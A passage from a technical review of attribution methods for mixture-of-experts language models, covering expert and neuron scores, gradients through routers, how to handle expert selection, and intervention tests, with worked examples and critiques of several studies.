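$$S_i = g_i\,E_i(x)\cdot t = \sum_n S_{i,n}, \qquad S_{\text{shared}} = E_{\text{shared}}(x)\cdot t, \qquad y\cdot t = \sum_{i\in\mathcal{K}} S_i + S_{\text{shared}}$$

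In Li and colleagues' formulation, the shared expert also has a weight. Freezing that weight and multiplying $S_{\text{shared}}$ by it keeps the sum exact. The formula is the same whether the router's softmax runs over all experts or only the selected ones, because it uses whatever weights the forward pass produced.

Here is a made-up layer with eight routed experts, two of them selected, and a shared expert without a weight:

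| Part | Gate weight | Output · target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Expert 5 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Shared expert | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Six other experts | 0 | not computed | 0 |
| Layer total | | | 2.4 |

Expert 5 contributes more than expert 3 despite its smaller gate weight, so gate weights alone are a poor guide to importance. A selected expert may also output a vector near zero, so Herbst and colleagues find text on which an expert is active by ranking text by $g_i\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$, the length of the vector the expert adds to the stream. That length measures how much the expert adds in any direction, whereas $S_i$ measures only what it adds along the target.

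An expert's score can also be small because large neuron scores cancel out. If one neuron in an expert scores 3.0 and another scores −2.9, the expert scores 0.1 and looks irrelevant, though removing either neuron alone would change the layer's contribution substantially. Whether to report scores per expert or per neuron therefore depends on how much the scores of an expert's neurons share the same sign.

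Herbst and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts from neuron activations in 12 models. Classifiers that used a single expert neuron often did nearly as well as those that used many, while classifiers that used a single neuron from a dense model did poorly. The comparison somewhat favors expert models because, for each concept, the researchers kept the best classifier in the whole model. That was the best of 1,024 experts in OLMoE but the best of only 32 layers in the dense OLMo-7B.

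### Experts that the router did not select

An unselected expert has $g_i = 0$ and does not run, so its score is exactly zero. This is correct for the forward pass, because deleting the expert's weights would not change the output at that position as long as the router's choice stayed the same.

The score does not measure what the expert would have done if the router had selected it. To measure that, we would have to run the expert and decide whether it replaces a selected expert or is added to them. In many models, adding it would shrink every other gate weight. The result would depend on this choice, so there is no single score for an expert the router did not select.

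These zeros also complicate averages over many prompts. An expert that runs on one token in eight and scores 0.8 each time has the same mean as one that runs on every token and scores 0.1, even though the first is a specialist and the second is closer to a shared expert. It is safer to report separately how often the router selects an expert and the expert's average score when selected.

### Direct attribution to experts in OLMoE

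Herbst and colleagues tested expert scores on OLMoE-1B-7B with direct logit attribution, which is the formula for $S_i$ with the unembedding vector $u$ in place of the effective target. They wanted to check short descriptions of what each expert does, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, wrote these descriptions. For each expert, it was given the 20 text sequences on which the expert's output vectors were longest, and the three tokens that the expert promoted most at its peaks. The same model then tried to use the description to distinguish text on which the expert was active from text on which other experts in the layer were active. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.8 for most experts.

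For the attribution test, the researchers picked 10 experts at random from each of layers 4, 9 and 14. Gemini generated 20 cases per expert from the description alone, and the researchers checked the cases by hand. Each case has a trigger word, where the expert should activate, and a target word that it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. The researchers then ranked all 64 experts in the layer by their direct contribution to the target word.

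On most of these matched prompts, the expert ranked first or elsewhere in the top eight. In 80% of cases on control prompts, which were written for other experts in the same layer, the router did not select it.

The top-eight result is weaker than it sounds. OLMoE selects eight experts per token and the other 56 score zero, so any selected expert with a positive score is in the top eight. A top-eight rank therefore shows only that the router selected the expert and that the expert's output pointed at least slightly toward the target. Ranking first is more informative, because an expert chosen at random from the eight selected would rank first one time in eight.

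A router that picked eight of 64 experts at random would leave out any given expert 87.5% of the time. On the control prompts, the router left out the tested experts slightly less often than that, so these prompts do not show that it routes unsuitable text away from them. The evidence comes from the contrast with the matched prompts, on which the router consistently selected those experts.

So the test shows that a short description can predict, on new text, when the router will pick an expert and roughly which words the expert will promote. Herbst and colleagues go further, calling the test "causal attribution" and concluding that it captures the model's true causal mechanics. But they did not remove or change any expert in it. Ablation is needed to find out whether the model's output depends on an expert, because later layers could cancel the expert's contribution, as happens to the first-layer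 head in GELU-4L, and another expert might supply the same word if this one were gone.

Two details of the setup add to the doubt. The descriptions were based on the tokens each expert promotes, and the test measured promotion in nearly the same way. It therefore checks whether the pattern holds on new text, but not whether the measure is right. Also, a third of the tested experts are in layer 4 of 16, although Herbst and colleagues elsewhere in the paper call vocabulary projections from early layers noisy and inaccurate.

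### Log-probability scores

Two other studies score experts by the change in the right token's log-probability. Their starting point is a score for dense models from *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023). Let $z$ be the residual stream before a component adds its output $c$, and let $p(w\mid z)$ be the probability of token $w$ if the model read its prediction straight from $z$, skipping all later layers. The score is

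$$I(c) = \log p(w\mid z + c) - \log p(w\mid z)$$

Yu and Ananiadou compared it with seven alternatives on Llama-7B and GPT-2 Large. It picked out more important neurons than either the log-probability of the neuron's output on its own or the increase in plain probability.

This score, unlike a logit score, is higher when a component lowers the logits of competing tokens. It leaves out any effect the component's output has through later layers, as direct logit attribution does.

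The logarithm makes the score nonlinear, so the scores of experts in one layer no longer sum to their combined effect. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, the stream gives both the same logit, and two experts each raise the correct token's logit by 2. Each expert alone raises the log-probability by 0.57. Together they raise it by 0.67, less than the 1.13 their scores sum to. If the correct token had started 4 logits behind, each expert would have scored 1.89 for the same output.

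If each whole block is scored from the point where the previous one ended, the block scores sum to the log-probability at the end of the model minus the log-probability read from the embedding. This matters for the comparison by Li and colleagues.

### Comparing dense and expert models

Li and colleagues put the gate weight inside the score. For a vector $v_i$ written by expert $i$,

$$I(v_i) = \log p(w\mid z + g_i v_i) - \log p(w\mid z)$$

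An unselected expert also scores zero here. They applied the score to three mixture-of-experts models and three dense ones on 12 kinds of relation, such as a country and its capital. The table gives each model's total gains for the feed-forward (or expert) layers and for attention, with the sum of the two added.

| Model | Type | Layers | Feed-forward gain | Attention gain | Sum | Feed-forward gain per layer |
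|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | dense | 32 | 5.16 | 4.03 | 9.19 | 0.161 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | dense | 32 | 6.49 | 4.14 | 10.63 | 0.203 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | experts | 24 | 7.36 | 3.18 | 10.54 | 0.307 |
| Mistral-7B | dense | 32 | 6.74 | 2.96 | 9.70 | 0.211 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | experts | 32 | 6.79 | 3.03 | 9.82 | 0.212 |
| OLMoE | experts | 16 | 4.98 | 4.40 | 9.38 | 0.311 |

The paper's main result, that mixture-of-experts models are 37% more efficient per layer, comes from the two Qwen models. The text gives their values as 0.294 and 0.213, but the values in the table would make the gap 51%.

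Either way, most of the gap comes from dividing by the number of layers. Qwen1.5-MoE's total feed-forward gain is only 13% higher than Qwen1.5-7B's, but that gain is spread over 24 layers instead of 32. Of the six models, OLMoE has the highest gain per layer but the lowest total. Mixtral and Mistral have the same depth, and their gains per layer are nearly identical.

This is expected from a score that adds up across blocks. The two gains sum to between 9.2 and 10.6 for every model, because each starts with a near-useless guess and ends with a good one. A model with fewer layers therefore necessarily gains more in each layer. I would not read the result as evidence that experts store or process knowledge more efficiently.

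The scores are more informative about which experts matter within one model. In Qwen1.5-MoE, about 75% of the 100 highest-scoring neurons belong to shared experts, which make up half of the neurons that run on each token. Among the top 300, the figure falls to 62%.

Li and colleagues also restricted which experts could run. They report how often the right answer is among the model's top ten predictions:

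| Qwen1.5-MoE configuration | Right answer in top ten |
|---|---|
| Top routed expert only | 0% |
| Shared expert only | 3% |
| Shared expert and second-ranked expert | 4% |
| Shared expert and top routed expert | 82% |
| Shared expert and top four (normal) | 85% |

Neither the shared expert nor the top routed expert is useful alone, but together they recover nearly all of the performance. Additive scores cannot express this dependence, because they would give each expert part of the credit without showing that both are required.

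As a further check, Li and colleagues blocked the top ten experts for each relation and measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For capital cities, it fell from 0.71 to 0.40 in Qwen1.5-MoE and from 1.0 to 0.76 in OLMoE. The OLMoE drop is 24%, not 76% as the abstract states. Qwen1.5-MoE, which has a shared expert, lost more on this relation, but OLMoE lost more on most of the others. On national languages, for example, OLMoE fell from 0.96 to 0.68, while Qwen1.5-MoE barely changed.

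The caption describes the blocked experts as the most frequently selected ones, so blocking them doesn't really test the attribution scores. There is also no comparison with blocking ten random experts.

In one of their interventions, suppressing a single attention head in Qwen1.5-MoE cut the average gate weight of the top four experts by 54% and the mean reciprocal rank by 29%. Attribution with frozen routing gives that head no credit for its effect on the gate weights.

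### Scores over the course of training

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, apply the same idea to single neurons and call it Gated-LPI, for log-probability increase. With $a_{i,n}$ the activation of neuron $n$ in expert $i$, the score is

$$I_{i,n} = \log p\!\left(w\mid z + g_i\,a_{i,n}\,w_D^{(i,n)}\right) - \log p(w\mid z)$$

The paper describes an expert as a two-layer network without a separate up projection. For a SwiGLU expert, $a_{i,n}$ is $\mathrm{SiLU}(s_{i,n})\,v_{i,n}$, and the fixed-routing rule scores the vector added to $z$.

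Wang and colleagues tracked the scores during the training of OLMoE-1B-7B and OLMo-7B, using 906 factual and linguistic examples. The set of important neurons was much more stable in OLMoE, the mixture-of-experts model. Between 100,000 and 600,000 training steps, the top 1% of feed-forward neurons at successive checkpoints overlapped by 25% on average in OLMoE and by 6% in OLMo. From one checkpoint to the next, the 1% of neurons that gained the most importance accounted for 49% of all increases in OLMoE, compared with 26% in OLMo.

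Some of this concentration may arise because a neuron scores zero on any token for which the router skips its expert. Only an eighth of OLMoE's expert neurons run on a given token, so the top 1% of all neurons could be as much as 8% of those that ran. The two models also differ in depth and training data, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge the data as a possible confound.

As a check, they masked the top-ranked parts and measured the relative drop in how often the right answer was in the top ten:

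| Masked parts | OLMoE | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Top attention head | 0.06% | 16.46% |
| Top ten attention heads | 9.44% | 50.43% |
| Top 1% of feed-forward neurons | 35.47% | 96.19% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that expert models store knowledge in a more distributed and robust way. Masking ten attention heads degraded OLMoE less than OLMo, even though ten heads are about 4% of the heads in OLMoE and only 1% in OLMo. The neuron result is harder to interpret, since some of the masked neurons would not have run anyway.

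The same numbers could mean that Gated-LPI's scores work less well on OLMoE. Judged by how much removing the top-ranked neurons disrupts each model, Gated-LPI does much better on the dense one. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with random masks or other ranking methods. If a different ranking found 1% of OLMoE's neurons whose removal severely impaired it, the model's apparent robustness would be at least partly due to Gated-LPI missing important neurons.

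## Propagating through the router

A method can credit earlier components for their influence on routing only if it carries the effective target back through the router as well as the experts. One such component is the attention head that raises gate weights in Qwen1.5-MoE.

The router uses its scores to select the experts and to compute their gate weights. The gate weights change smoothly with the scores, so the softmax rule from attention also applies to them. But the selection changes in jumps, so a derivative cannot capture how the scores affect it.

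### The rule for gate weights

Let $c_i = E_i(x)\cdot t$ be the contribution of expert $i$ before the layer multiplies it by the gate weight. If the softmax runs over the selected experts only, the routed part of the layer's score is a weighted mean of these contributions:

$$S = \sum_{i\in\mathcal{K}} g_i\,c_i$$

Changing one router score changes every gate weight. The derivative $\partial g_j/\partial r_i$ is $g_i(1-g_i)$ when $j=i$ and $-g_i g_j$ otherwise, and summing over the selected experts gives

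$$\delta_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial r_i} = g_i\,(c_i - S)$$

So a higher router score for an expert raises the output only if that expert contributes more than the weighted mean. In most models, $r_i$ is the dot product of $x$ with a weight vector $w_R^{(i)}$, which makes the backward rule for the router

$$g_{\text{router}}(t) = \sum_{i\in\mathcal{K}} \delta_i\,w_R^{(i)}$$

Jantsch and colleagues derive the same formula for attention scores, but no paper has yet tested target propagation with this rule on a router.

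Suppose the layer selects expert A, with a router score of 2 and a contribution of 3, and expert B, with a router score of 1 and a contribution of 1. The gate weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the routed score is 2.46. The sensitivities are 0.39 for A and −0.39 for B. Although B's contribution is positive, an earlier component that raises B's router score gets negative credit, because it moves weight from A to B.

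The rule adds almost no computation, since the method already computes every $c_i$ to score the experts. It has no effect in a model that selects a single expert and applies the softmax to that expert alone, because the gate weight is then always 1 and any influence on the router acts through which expert is selected.

### Sigmoid gates and renormalization

The propagation rule depends on how the model computes its gate weights, which varies between models. Some models apply the softmax to all experts, select the top $k$ and then renormalize the selected weights to sum to one. This gives the same weights as a softmax over only the selected experts, because the shared denominator cancels.

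Without renormalization, the unselected experts stay in the softmax denominator. A selected expert still has a sensitivity of $g_i(c_i - S)$. An unselected expert $j$ with softmax probability $p_j$ now has a sensitivity of $-p_j S$, because raising its score takes weight away from the selected experts. This sensitivity does not depend on what expert $j$ would contribute if the router selected it.

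A sigmoid gate, $g_i = \sigma(r_i)$, depends only on its own expert's score, so the experts do not compete for weight and the sensitivity is $g_i(1-g_i)\,c_i$. Some models, including DeepSeek-V3, renormalize sigmoid gates over the selected experts. That brings the competition back, with an extra factor:

$$\delta_i = g_i\,\bigl(1-\sigma(r_i)\bigr)\,(c_i - S)$$

The table adds an expert C to the example. Its router score is just below 1, so the layer does not select it. The example has no other experts.

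| Gate formula | Weights of A and B | Routed score | Sensitivity to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over selected experts | 0.73, 0.27 | 2.46 | 0.39 | −0.39 | 0 |
| Softmax over all, not renormalized | 0.58, 0.21 | 1.94 | 0.61 | −0.20 | −0.41 |
| Independent sigmoids | 0.88, 0.73 | 3.37 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Sigmoids, renormalized | 0.55, 0.45 | 2.09 | 0.06 | −0.13 | 0 |

The sensitivity to B is positive in one row and negative in the other three, so an implementation with the wrong gate formula can give a component's credit the wrong sign. Two papers that study OLMoE give different formulas. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, describe the standard layer as a softmax over all experts without renormalization, while Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, write it as a softmax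 over the selected experts. It is therefore safer to take the formula from the model's code than from the literature.

### Three factors in an expert neuron

In an expert neuron, the gate weight joins the activation and the content as a third input-dependent factor, so the product split needs a third weight:

$$\mu_{\text{up}} + \mu_{\text{gate}} + \mu_{\text{router}} = 1$$

The up and gate paths each return the full score, as they do with the routing frozen. As with the query and key paths in attention, the router path returns only a covariance, here $\sum_i \delta_i r_i$, between the router scores and the contributions. The layer as a whole returns

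$$(\mu_{\text{up}} + \mu_{\text{gate}})\,S + \mu_{\text{router}}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{K}}\delta_i r_i$$

In the example with A and B, the router path returns only 0.39. With a third of the weight on each path, the layer returns 1.77 of its 2.46, a loss of 28%.

Either of two changes to the router path would restore conservation. The first uses the ratio rule, which treats each gate weight as $r_i$ times the constant $g_i/r_i$. The second keeps the derivative but scales up the whole router path until it returns $S$.

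| Router path | Returned by router path | Layer total, one third each | Conserves | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax derivative | 0.39 | 1.77 | no | loses part of the score |
| Ratio rule | 2.46 | 2.46 | yes | wrong sign for B |
| Rescaled derivative | 2.46 | 2.46 | yes | scaling factor can grow without limit |

The ratio rule gives B's router score a coefficient of +0.27, although raising that score lowers the output. As in attention, the coefficient also depends on an offset that has no effect on the model. The rescaled version multiplies the derivative by 6.3 in this example. This factor becomes very large when the selected experts make similar contributions, which is when the gate weights matter least.

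No paper has tested any of these three-way splits. The plain derivative looks like the safest choice, with the missing score reported as a separate bias term rather than redistributed to earlier components. For attention, Jantsch and colleagues measured the missing score on 200 factual prompts and found that the bias terms absorbed about 2.3% of the score per layer. At the input, the normalized gap between the scores and the logit was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input. There is no such measurement for routers.

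The best value of $\mu_{\text{router}}$ is also unclear. The sensitivity sweep on dense models favoured the control paths for ranking components, but those models had no router. Splitting the weight equally among the three factors would put two thirds of it on control, while a split of one half, one quarter and one quarter would keep half on content. A shared expert without a gate weight has only two factors, so it keeps the dense rule.

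### Why the selection has no useful gradient

In the example, suppose that expert C would contribute −2 if it ran and that the softmax runs over the selected experts. While C's router score is below 1, the layer does not run C, so the routed score stays at 2.46 and its derivative with respect to C's router score is zero.

When C's router score reaches 1, C replaces B. The gate weights are still 0.73 and 0.27, but the smaller weight now multiplies −2 instead of 1, so the routed score drops from 2.46 to 1.66. Above 1, the routed score falls smoothly as C gains weight, reaching 1.11 when C's router score is 1.5. If C contributed +2, the swap would raise the routed score to 2.73. The derivative just below the threshold is zero in both cases, so it can't be used to predict the size or direction of the jump.

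The jump equals the gate weight at the threshold times the difference between the two experts' contributions, here $0.27 \times 3 = 0.81$. With a softmax over $k$ selected experts, the lowest weight is at most $1/k$. One swap at the threshold can therefore change the routed score by up to half of the difference in Mixtral, which selects two experts, but by at most an eighth in a layer that selects eight and renormalizes. Swaps can still matter when $k$ is large, because a token passes through many routers and a change in one layer can change the selection in later ones.

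### Four ways to handle the selection

The simplest option is to freeze the selection and let only the gate weights vary. This gives an exact account of which experts contributed along the route the model took, but it assigns no credit to a component whose only effect was to get expert B selected instead of expert C.

**Attributing the margin.** A second option is to explain the selection separately. Lasy and colleagues define an expert's routing margin as its router score minus the $k$-th largest score among the other experts:

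$$m_i = r_i - \tau_i$$

An expert's margin is positive if the layer selects that expert and negative otherwise. With C's router score at 0.99, the margin is 0.01 for B and −0.01 for C. The margin has a useful gradient, unlike the selection. When normalization is frozen, an earlier component's share of B's margin over C is the dot product of its output with the difference between the two experts' router weight vectors.

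Lasy and colleagues attribute the margin to features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction ideally stands for one concept. A feature's score is its activation times the gradient of the margin along its direction, which estimates how much the margin would fall without the feature.

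The scores were tested by training classifiers to predict the routing in gpt-oss-20b from the highest-ranked features. Features chosen by margin attribution predicted the routing better than those chosen by two simpler criteria: the difference in a feature's average activation with and without the expert selected, and the alignment between the feature's direction and the expert's router weights. The advantage disappeared for large sets of features. This comparison shows that the chosen features predict the routing, but not that removing them would change it.

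The margins also seem to depend on many features at once. In layer 20, a classifier that could use only one active feature per token reached an F1 score of 0.28, while one that could use 128 reached 0.79. Lasy and colleagues also note that removing a feature can change which expert sets the threshold, which the gradient estimate does not account for. Models such as DeepSeek-V3 add a load-balancing bias to the scores when selecting experts but not when computing gate weights, so for these models the margin has to include that bias.

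A margin score measures support for selecting an expert, not the effect of the selection on the output. A component that contributes 0.5 to B's margin may have determined the route, but the margin alone is not enough to tell whether B was a better choice than C. One could multiply each component's share of the margin by 0.81, the amount by which the swap would worsen the result, but no paper has tested this, and the shares become huge when the margin is near zero.

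**Smoothing the selection.** A third option is to replace the hard choice with a gradual one by running all three experts, with a softmax over all of them. The routed score becomes 1.52, and the sensitivity to C's router score becomes −0.75, which has the right sign. But the scores then describe a model whose output is 1.52, while the real model's output is 2.46. In OLMoE, the layer would also have to run 64 experts per token instead of eight.

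Another kind of smoothing adds random noise to the comparison between B and C and averages the output. The result depends on the amount of noise, and nothing in the model determines the correct amount. Near the threshold, the sensitivity to C is about −3.2 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and −0.32 with a standard deviation of 1.

**Running the alternative route.** The last option is to run C in place of B and compare the results. For a fixed effective target, this gives the exact difference of 0.81 and requires running one additional expert. The comparison covers only this layer, so measuring changes in later routing requires a new forward pass from this point on. Experiments of this kind have measured the effects of alternative routes directly. The alternative also has to be chosen from many candidates, since a layer that selects eight of 64 experts has 448 possible single swaps per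 token and over four billion possible selections. The swap at the threshold is a natural choice because it is the one the router came closest to making.

| Option | Result for expert C | What the result describes | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the selection | 0 | the route that the model took | none |
| Attribute the margin | margin of −0.01, split among earlier components | why the layer did not select C | one dot product per component |
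| Smooth the selection | sensitivity of −0.75, or another value with other smoothing | a different model | up to all experts |
| Run the alternative | output lower by 0.81 | one specific swap | one expert per swap, or a new forward pass |

### Integrated Gradients with and without frozen selection

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) measured how much the jumps disturb a widely used attribution method. Nguyen argues that attribution scores have no clear meaning until the analyst states, among other things, which quantities were held fixed, and uses expert selection as one test case.

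Integrated Gradients scores input tokens by moving their embeddings in a straight line from a baseline, here all zeros, to their real values. It computes the gradient of the output at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the total change in the embedding. With enough steps, the scores for a smooth function sum to the change in output between the baseline and the real input.

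Jumps break this property. If C is selected at first and B replaces it partway along the path, the output jumps by 0.81 at that point. The gradients on either side do not include the jump, so the scores omit it no matter how many steps the method uses.

Nguyen tested this on OLMoE-1B-7B with 60 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, explaining the logit of each token in the model's short answers. In one setting, the router selected experts again at every step. In the other, the method reused the experts selected for the real input, and only the gate weights could change. The completeness residual is the share of the total output change that the scores miss.

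With the selection recomputed, the median residual was 56% at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. With the selection frozen, it fell from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. Freezing the selection gave a smaller residual on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 at 200.

This is good evidence that expert selection causes much of the problem in OLMoE. The remaining 17% residual is harder to explain. With the selection frozen, the model is smooth, so in exact arithmetic the residual should approach zero as the number of steps grows. Nguyen attributes the residual to the model's behaviour on the path rather than to an implementation error, because the same code was exact on a linear model. But a linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so even one step gives the right answer. The check can catch coding errors, but it cannot show whether 200 steps are enough for a real language model.

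A second experiment in the paper suggests that convergence can be slow. In Steerling-8B, a language model that fills in masked tokens in an order fixed before the attribution starts, the residual was 18% at 256 steps. An instruction-tuned version still had a residual of 13% at 2,048 steps. Nguyen warns against comparing residual sizes between Steerling-8B and OLMoE, but similar numerical error could plausibly account for some of the 17%.

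Pilot runs on Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral gave similar results, though the paper reports no figures for them. With recomputed selection, the residual was large and did not fall steadily. Freezing the selection changed the residual substantially but did not bring it close to zero. Nguyen adds that freezing nearly removed the residual in some other mixture-of-experts designs, which the paper does not name.

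The OLMoE scores were still useful for ranking tokens. Nguyen removed the highest-ranked tokens in order and compared the effect with random orderings. The attribution ranking did better for 91% of the answer tokens, and for 78% when Nguyen revealed tokens instead of removing them. The size of the residual correlated only weakly with the quality of the ranking (−0.26 and −0.22).

Beating a random order is weak evidence that a ranking is good, and the comparison does not distinguish frozen from recomputed selection. Freezing the selection clearly makes the scores add up better, but whether it also gives better rankings is an open question.

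### Tracing router scores to earlier components

A router score is a dot product with the normalized residual stream, just as a logit is at the end of the model. It can therefore be split among earlier components in the same way as in direct logit attribution. Li, Zhang and colleagues hold the normalization factor at its original value and write the score of expert $i$ as

$$r_i = \sum_c w_R^{(i)}\cdot \bar{c}$$

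where the sum runs over the token embedding and all earlier attention and expert outputs, and $\bar{c}$ is a component's output after the normalization. They go on to split attention outputs by head and source token, and layer outputs by expert.

A component that adds the same amount to every expert's score changes neither which experts the router selects nor, with a softmax, their gate weights. The researchers therefore measured a component's influence on a router by the variance of the amounts it adds to the experts' scores. They computed this on short text samples in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B.

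Except in the first few layers, the outputs of earlier mixture-of-experts layers usually influenced a router more than attention outputs did. The token embedding's influence faded quickly with depth. A few experts had an unusually lasting influence. In OLMoE, expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4 had their strongest influence around layer 6, while the influence of expert 30 in layer 2 kept growing through the final layer.

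Variance is a rather blunt measure, because it counts changes to all experts equally. Return to the example, with router scores of 2, 1 and 0.99 for A, B and C, and compare two earlier components:

| Component | Adds to A | Adds to B | Adds to C | Variance | Routed score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.002 | 1.62 |
| Q | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 2.05 |

Component Q has about 100 times the variance of component P. Removing Q leaves experts A and B selected and changes only their gate weights. Removing P replaces B with expert C and does about twice as much damage. A margin score would attribute the choice of B over C to P.

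Li, Zhang and colleagues also ran a small test of whether high variance goes with changes in which experts are selected. They zeroed each layer-1 expert's contribution to later router scores and recorded how far the originally selected experts moved in the ranking. Expert 9 had by far the largest effect in layers 5, 10 and 15. The test provides only limited causal evidence, because it subtracts a term from a sum without letting the rest of the model respond. Zeroing the contribution of a component that adds very different amounts to different experts' scores will nearly always reorder those experts.

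A separate ablation showed that expert 9 in layer 1 controls whether expert 14 in layer 4 becomes active, and that the two strongly influence later routing only when both are present. The decomposition misses this kind of dependence because, like direct logit attribution, it does not count expert 9's role in activating expert 14.

### An exact record of routing influences

*A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) builds a record of routing influences into the model. Its SA-MoE architecture gives each token a second vector with 128 entries, which the routers read but the experts do not. After each mixture-of-experts layer, a small learned module adds an update to this vector, with every entry clipped to between −5 and 5.

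Let $\Delta s_\ell$ be the update that remains after clipping in layer $\ell$, and let $w_{s,a}$ be the weights with which a later router reads the vector for expert $a$. The vector's contribution to the margin between experts $a$ and $b$ is then exactly

$$m_s^{a,b} = \sum_{\ell}\left(w_{s,a} - w_{s,b}\right)\cdot\Delta s_\ell$$

Javat and Kazakov call this sum the routing ledger. Suppose that updates from three layers contribute 0.6, 0.2 and −0.3 to the margin, so that the vector favours expert $a$ by 0.5. The router also reads the ordinary residual stream, and if that favours expert $b$ by 0.8, the router will score $b$ higher. The ledger would still give the vector's contribution exactly, but it would not explain why $b$ scored higher.

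Javat and Kazakov point out that the same algebra works for any recorded state that changes step by step, so exactness is not unique to SA-MoE. In an ordinary model with the normalization factor frozen, the contributions to a router score also add up exactly. The new part of SA-MoE is a small separate pathway that only the routers read, with updates that a researcher can remove one at a time.

They trained two small SA-MoE models, based on SmolLM2-135M and Gemma-270M, with about 1.4 billion parameters each. The addition increased computation by less than 1%, and perplexity stayed within 0.2% of matched ordinary models on average. The routers relied heavily on the new vector. Removing its contribution from a router changed the selected pair of experts in 88% of decisions in the SmolLM2 version and 70% in the Gemma version.

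To test whether the ledger identifies the updates that matter, the researchers picked 96 routing decisions per model and measured the margin between the second selected expert and the best unselected one. They removed earlier updates one at a time, let the rest of the model recompute, and compared the change in the margin with each update's score. They ran a similar test on components of ordinary mixture-of-experts models. The table gives the rank correlations.

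| Model | Scored parts | Score | SmolLM2 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-MoE | updates | size of the update | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| SA-MoE | updates | ledger | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| SA-MoE | updates | gradient times update | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary | components | decomposition by Li, Zhang and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary | components | gradient times component | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The SA-MoE figures come from one training run per model, and the others are averages over three runs. Results for the two kinds of model are not directly comparable because the scored parts differ, but within each kind the gradient-based score is the best predictor. An early update can change what the layers between it and the router compute, and those changes also reach the router. A gradient estimates these indirect effects too, whereas the ledger and the decomposition include only what the scored part itself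 adds to the router score.

Javat and Kazakov acknowledge this limit and describe the ledger as a record of one pathway, not a complete causal explanation. The ledger also requires training a new model, so it is unavailable for existing ones. The ordinary residual stream holds similar information. A classifier using a learned 128-dimensional part of it predicted later routing slightly better than one using the SA-MoE vector.

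For existing models, target propagation could in principle trace a routing decision the same way it traces a logit. The starting target would be the difference between two experts' router weight vectors instead of an unembedding vector, and the backward pass would include indirect effects through the layers in between. The gradient results make this look promising, but no paper has tested it.

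## Intervention tests in mixture-of-experts models

To test an expert's attribution score, a researcher removes or restores the expert and measures how the output changes. Researchers can remove an expert from a mixture-of-experts layer in several ways, and the choice of method can reverse the conclusion about whether the expert helped.

### Three ways to remove an expert

- *Zeroing* sets the expert's output to zero and keeps the other gate weights as they were.
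- *Renormalizing* removes the expert and scales up the remaining gate weights until they sum to one.
- *Replacing* blocks the expert, lets the router select the next-best one and recomputes the gate weights.

In the example from the previous section, experts A, B and C have router scores of 2, 1 and 0.99 and contributions of 3, 1 and −2. The layer selects A and B with gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27, which gives a routed score of 2.46. The table compares each expert's attribution under fixed routing with the drop in the routed score after removing that expert.

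| Measure | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution with fixed routing | 2.19 | 0.27 |
| Drop after zeroing | 2.19 | 0.27 |
| Drop after renormalizing | 1.46 | −0.54 |
| Drop after replacing with C | 2.95 | 0.80 |
| Same, if C contributed +2 | 0.96 | −0.27 |

B's attribution exactly matches the drop in score when B is zeroed. It doesn't match the change when the remaining weights are renormalized, because B's weight goes to the more useful expert A and the score rises. When C replaces B, the drop depends mostly on C, which B's attribution doesn't account for.

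Renormalizing in fact tests a different quantity. With a softmax over the selected experts, the drop is

$$S - \frac{S - g_i c_i}{1-g_i} = \frac{g_i\,(c_i - S)}{1-g_i} = \frac{\delta_i}{1-g_i}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the sensitivity of the routed score to the expert's router score. So the fixed-routing score predicts the effect of zeroing, and the sign of the router sensitivity predicts whether renormalizing helps or hurts.

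The two numbers match perfectly under zeroing because both are $g_i c_i$ by definition, so the match is not evidence for the method. The test becomes informative only when later layers can respond, and the experimenter must then decide whether to freeze their routers' selections. Suppose that a later layer selects expert D over expert F by a margin of 0.05, that B's output contributes 0.1 to this margin, and that replacing D with F would worsen the result by 0.9. With later selections frozen, zeroing B worsens the result by 0.27. If the later router can change its selection, it switches to F, and the result worsens by 1.17 in total.

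Replacing an expert and letting later routers respond to the change comes closest to ordinary use, because every layer still runs its usual number of experts with its usual total weight. But this measures the expert's advantage over its substitute, whereas zeroing the expert's output with routers frozen measures what it contributed under the model's original routing.

### Restoring one expert at a time

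Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, tested single experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B. They used prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured how far the logit of the right answer (Virginia) exceeded that of a wrong one (Milan). They added random noise to the subject's embeddings, which reduced this difference. They then restored parts of the clean run at the last token and measured how much of the difference returned (the "rescue").

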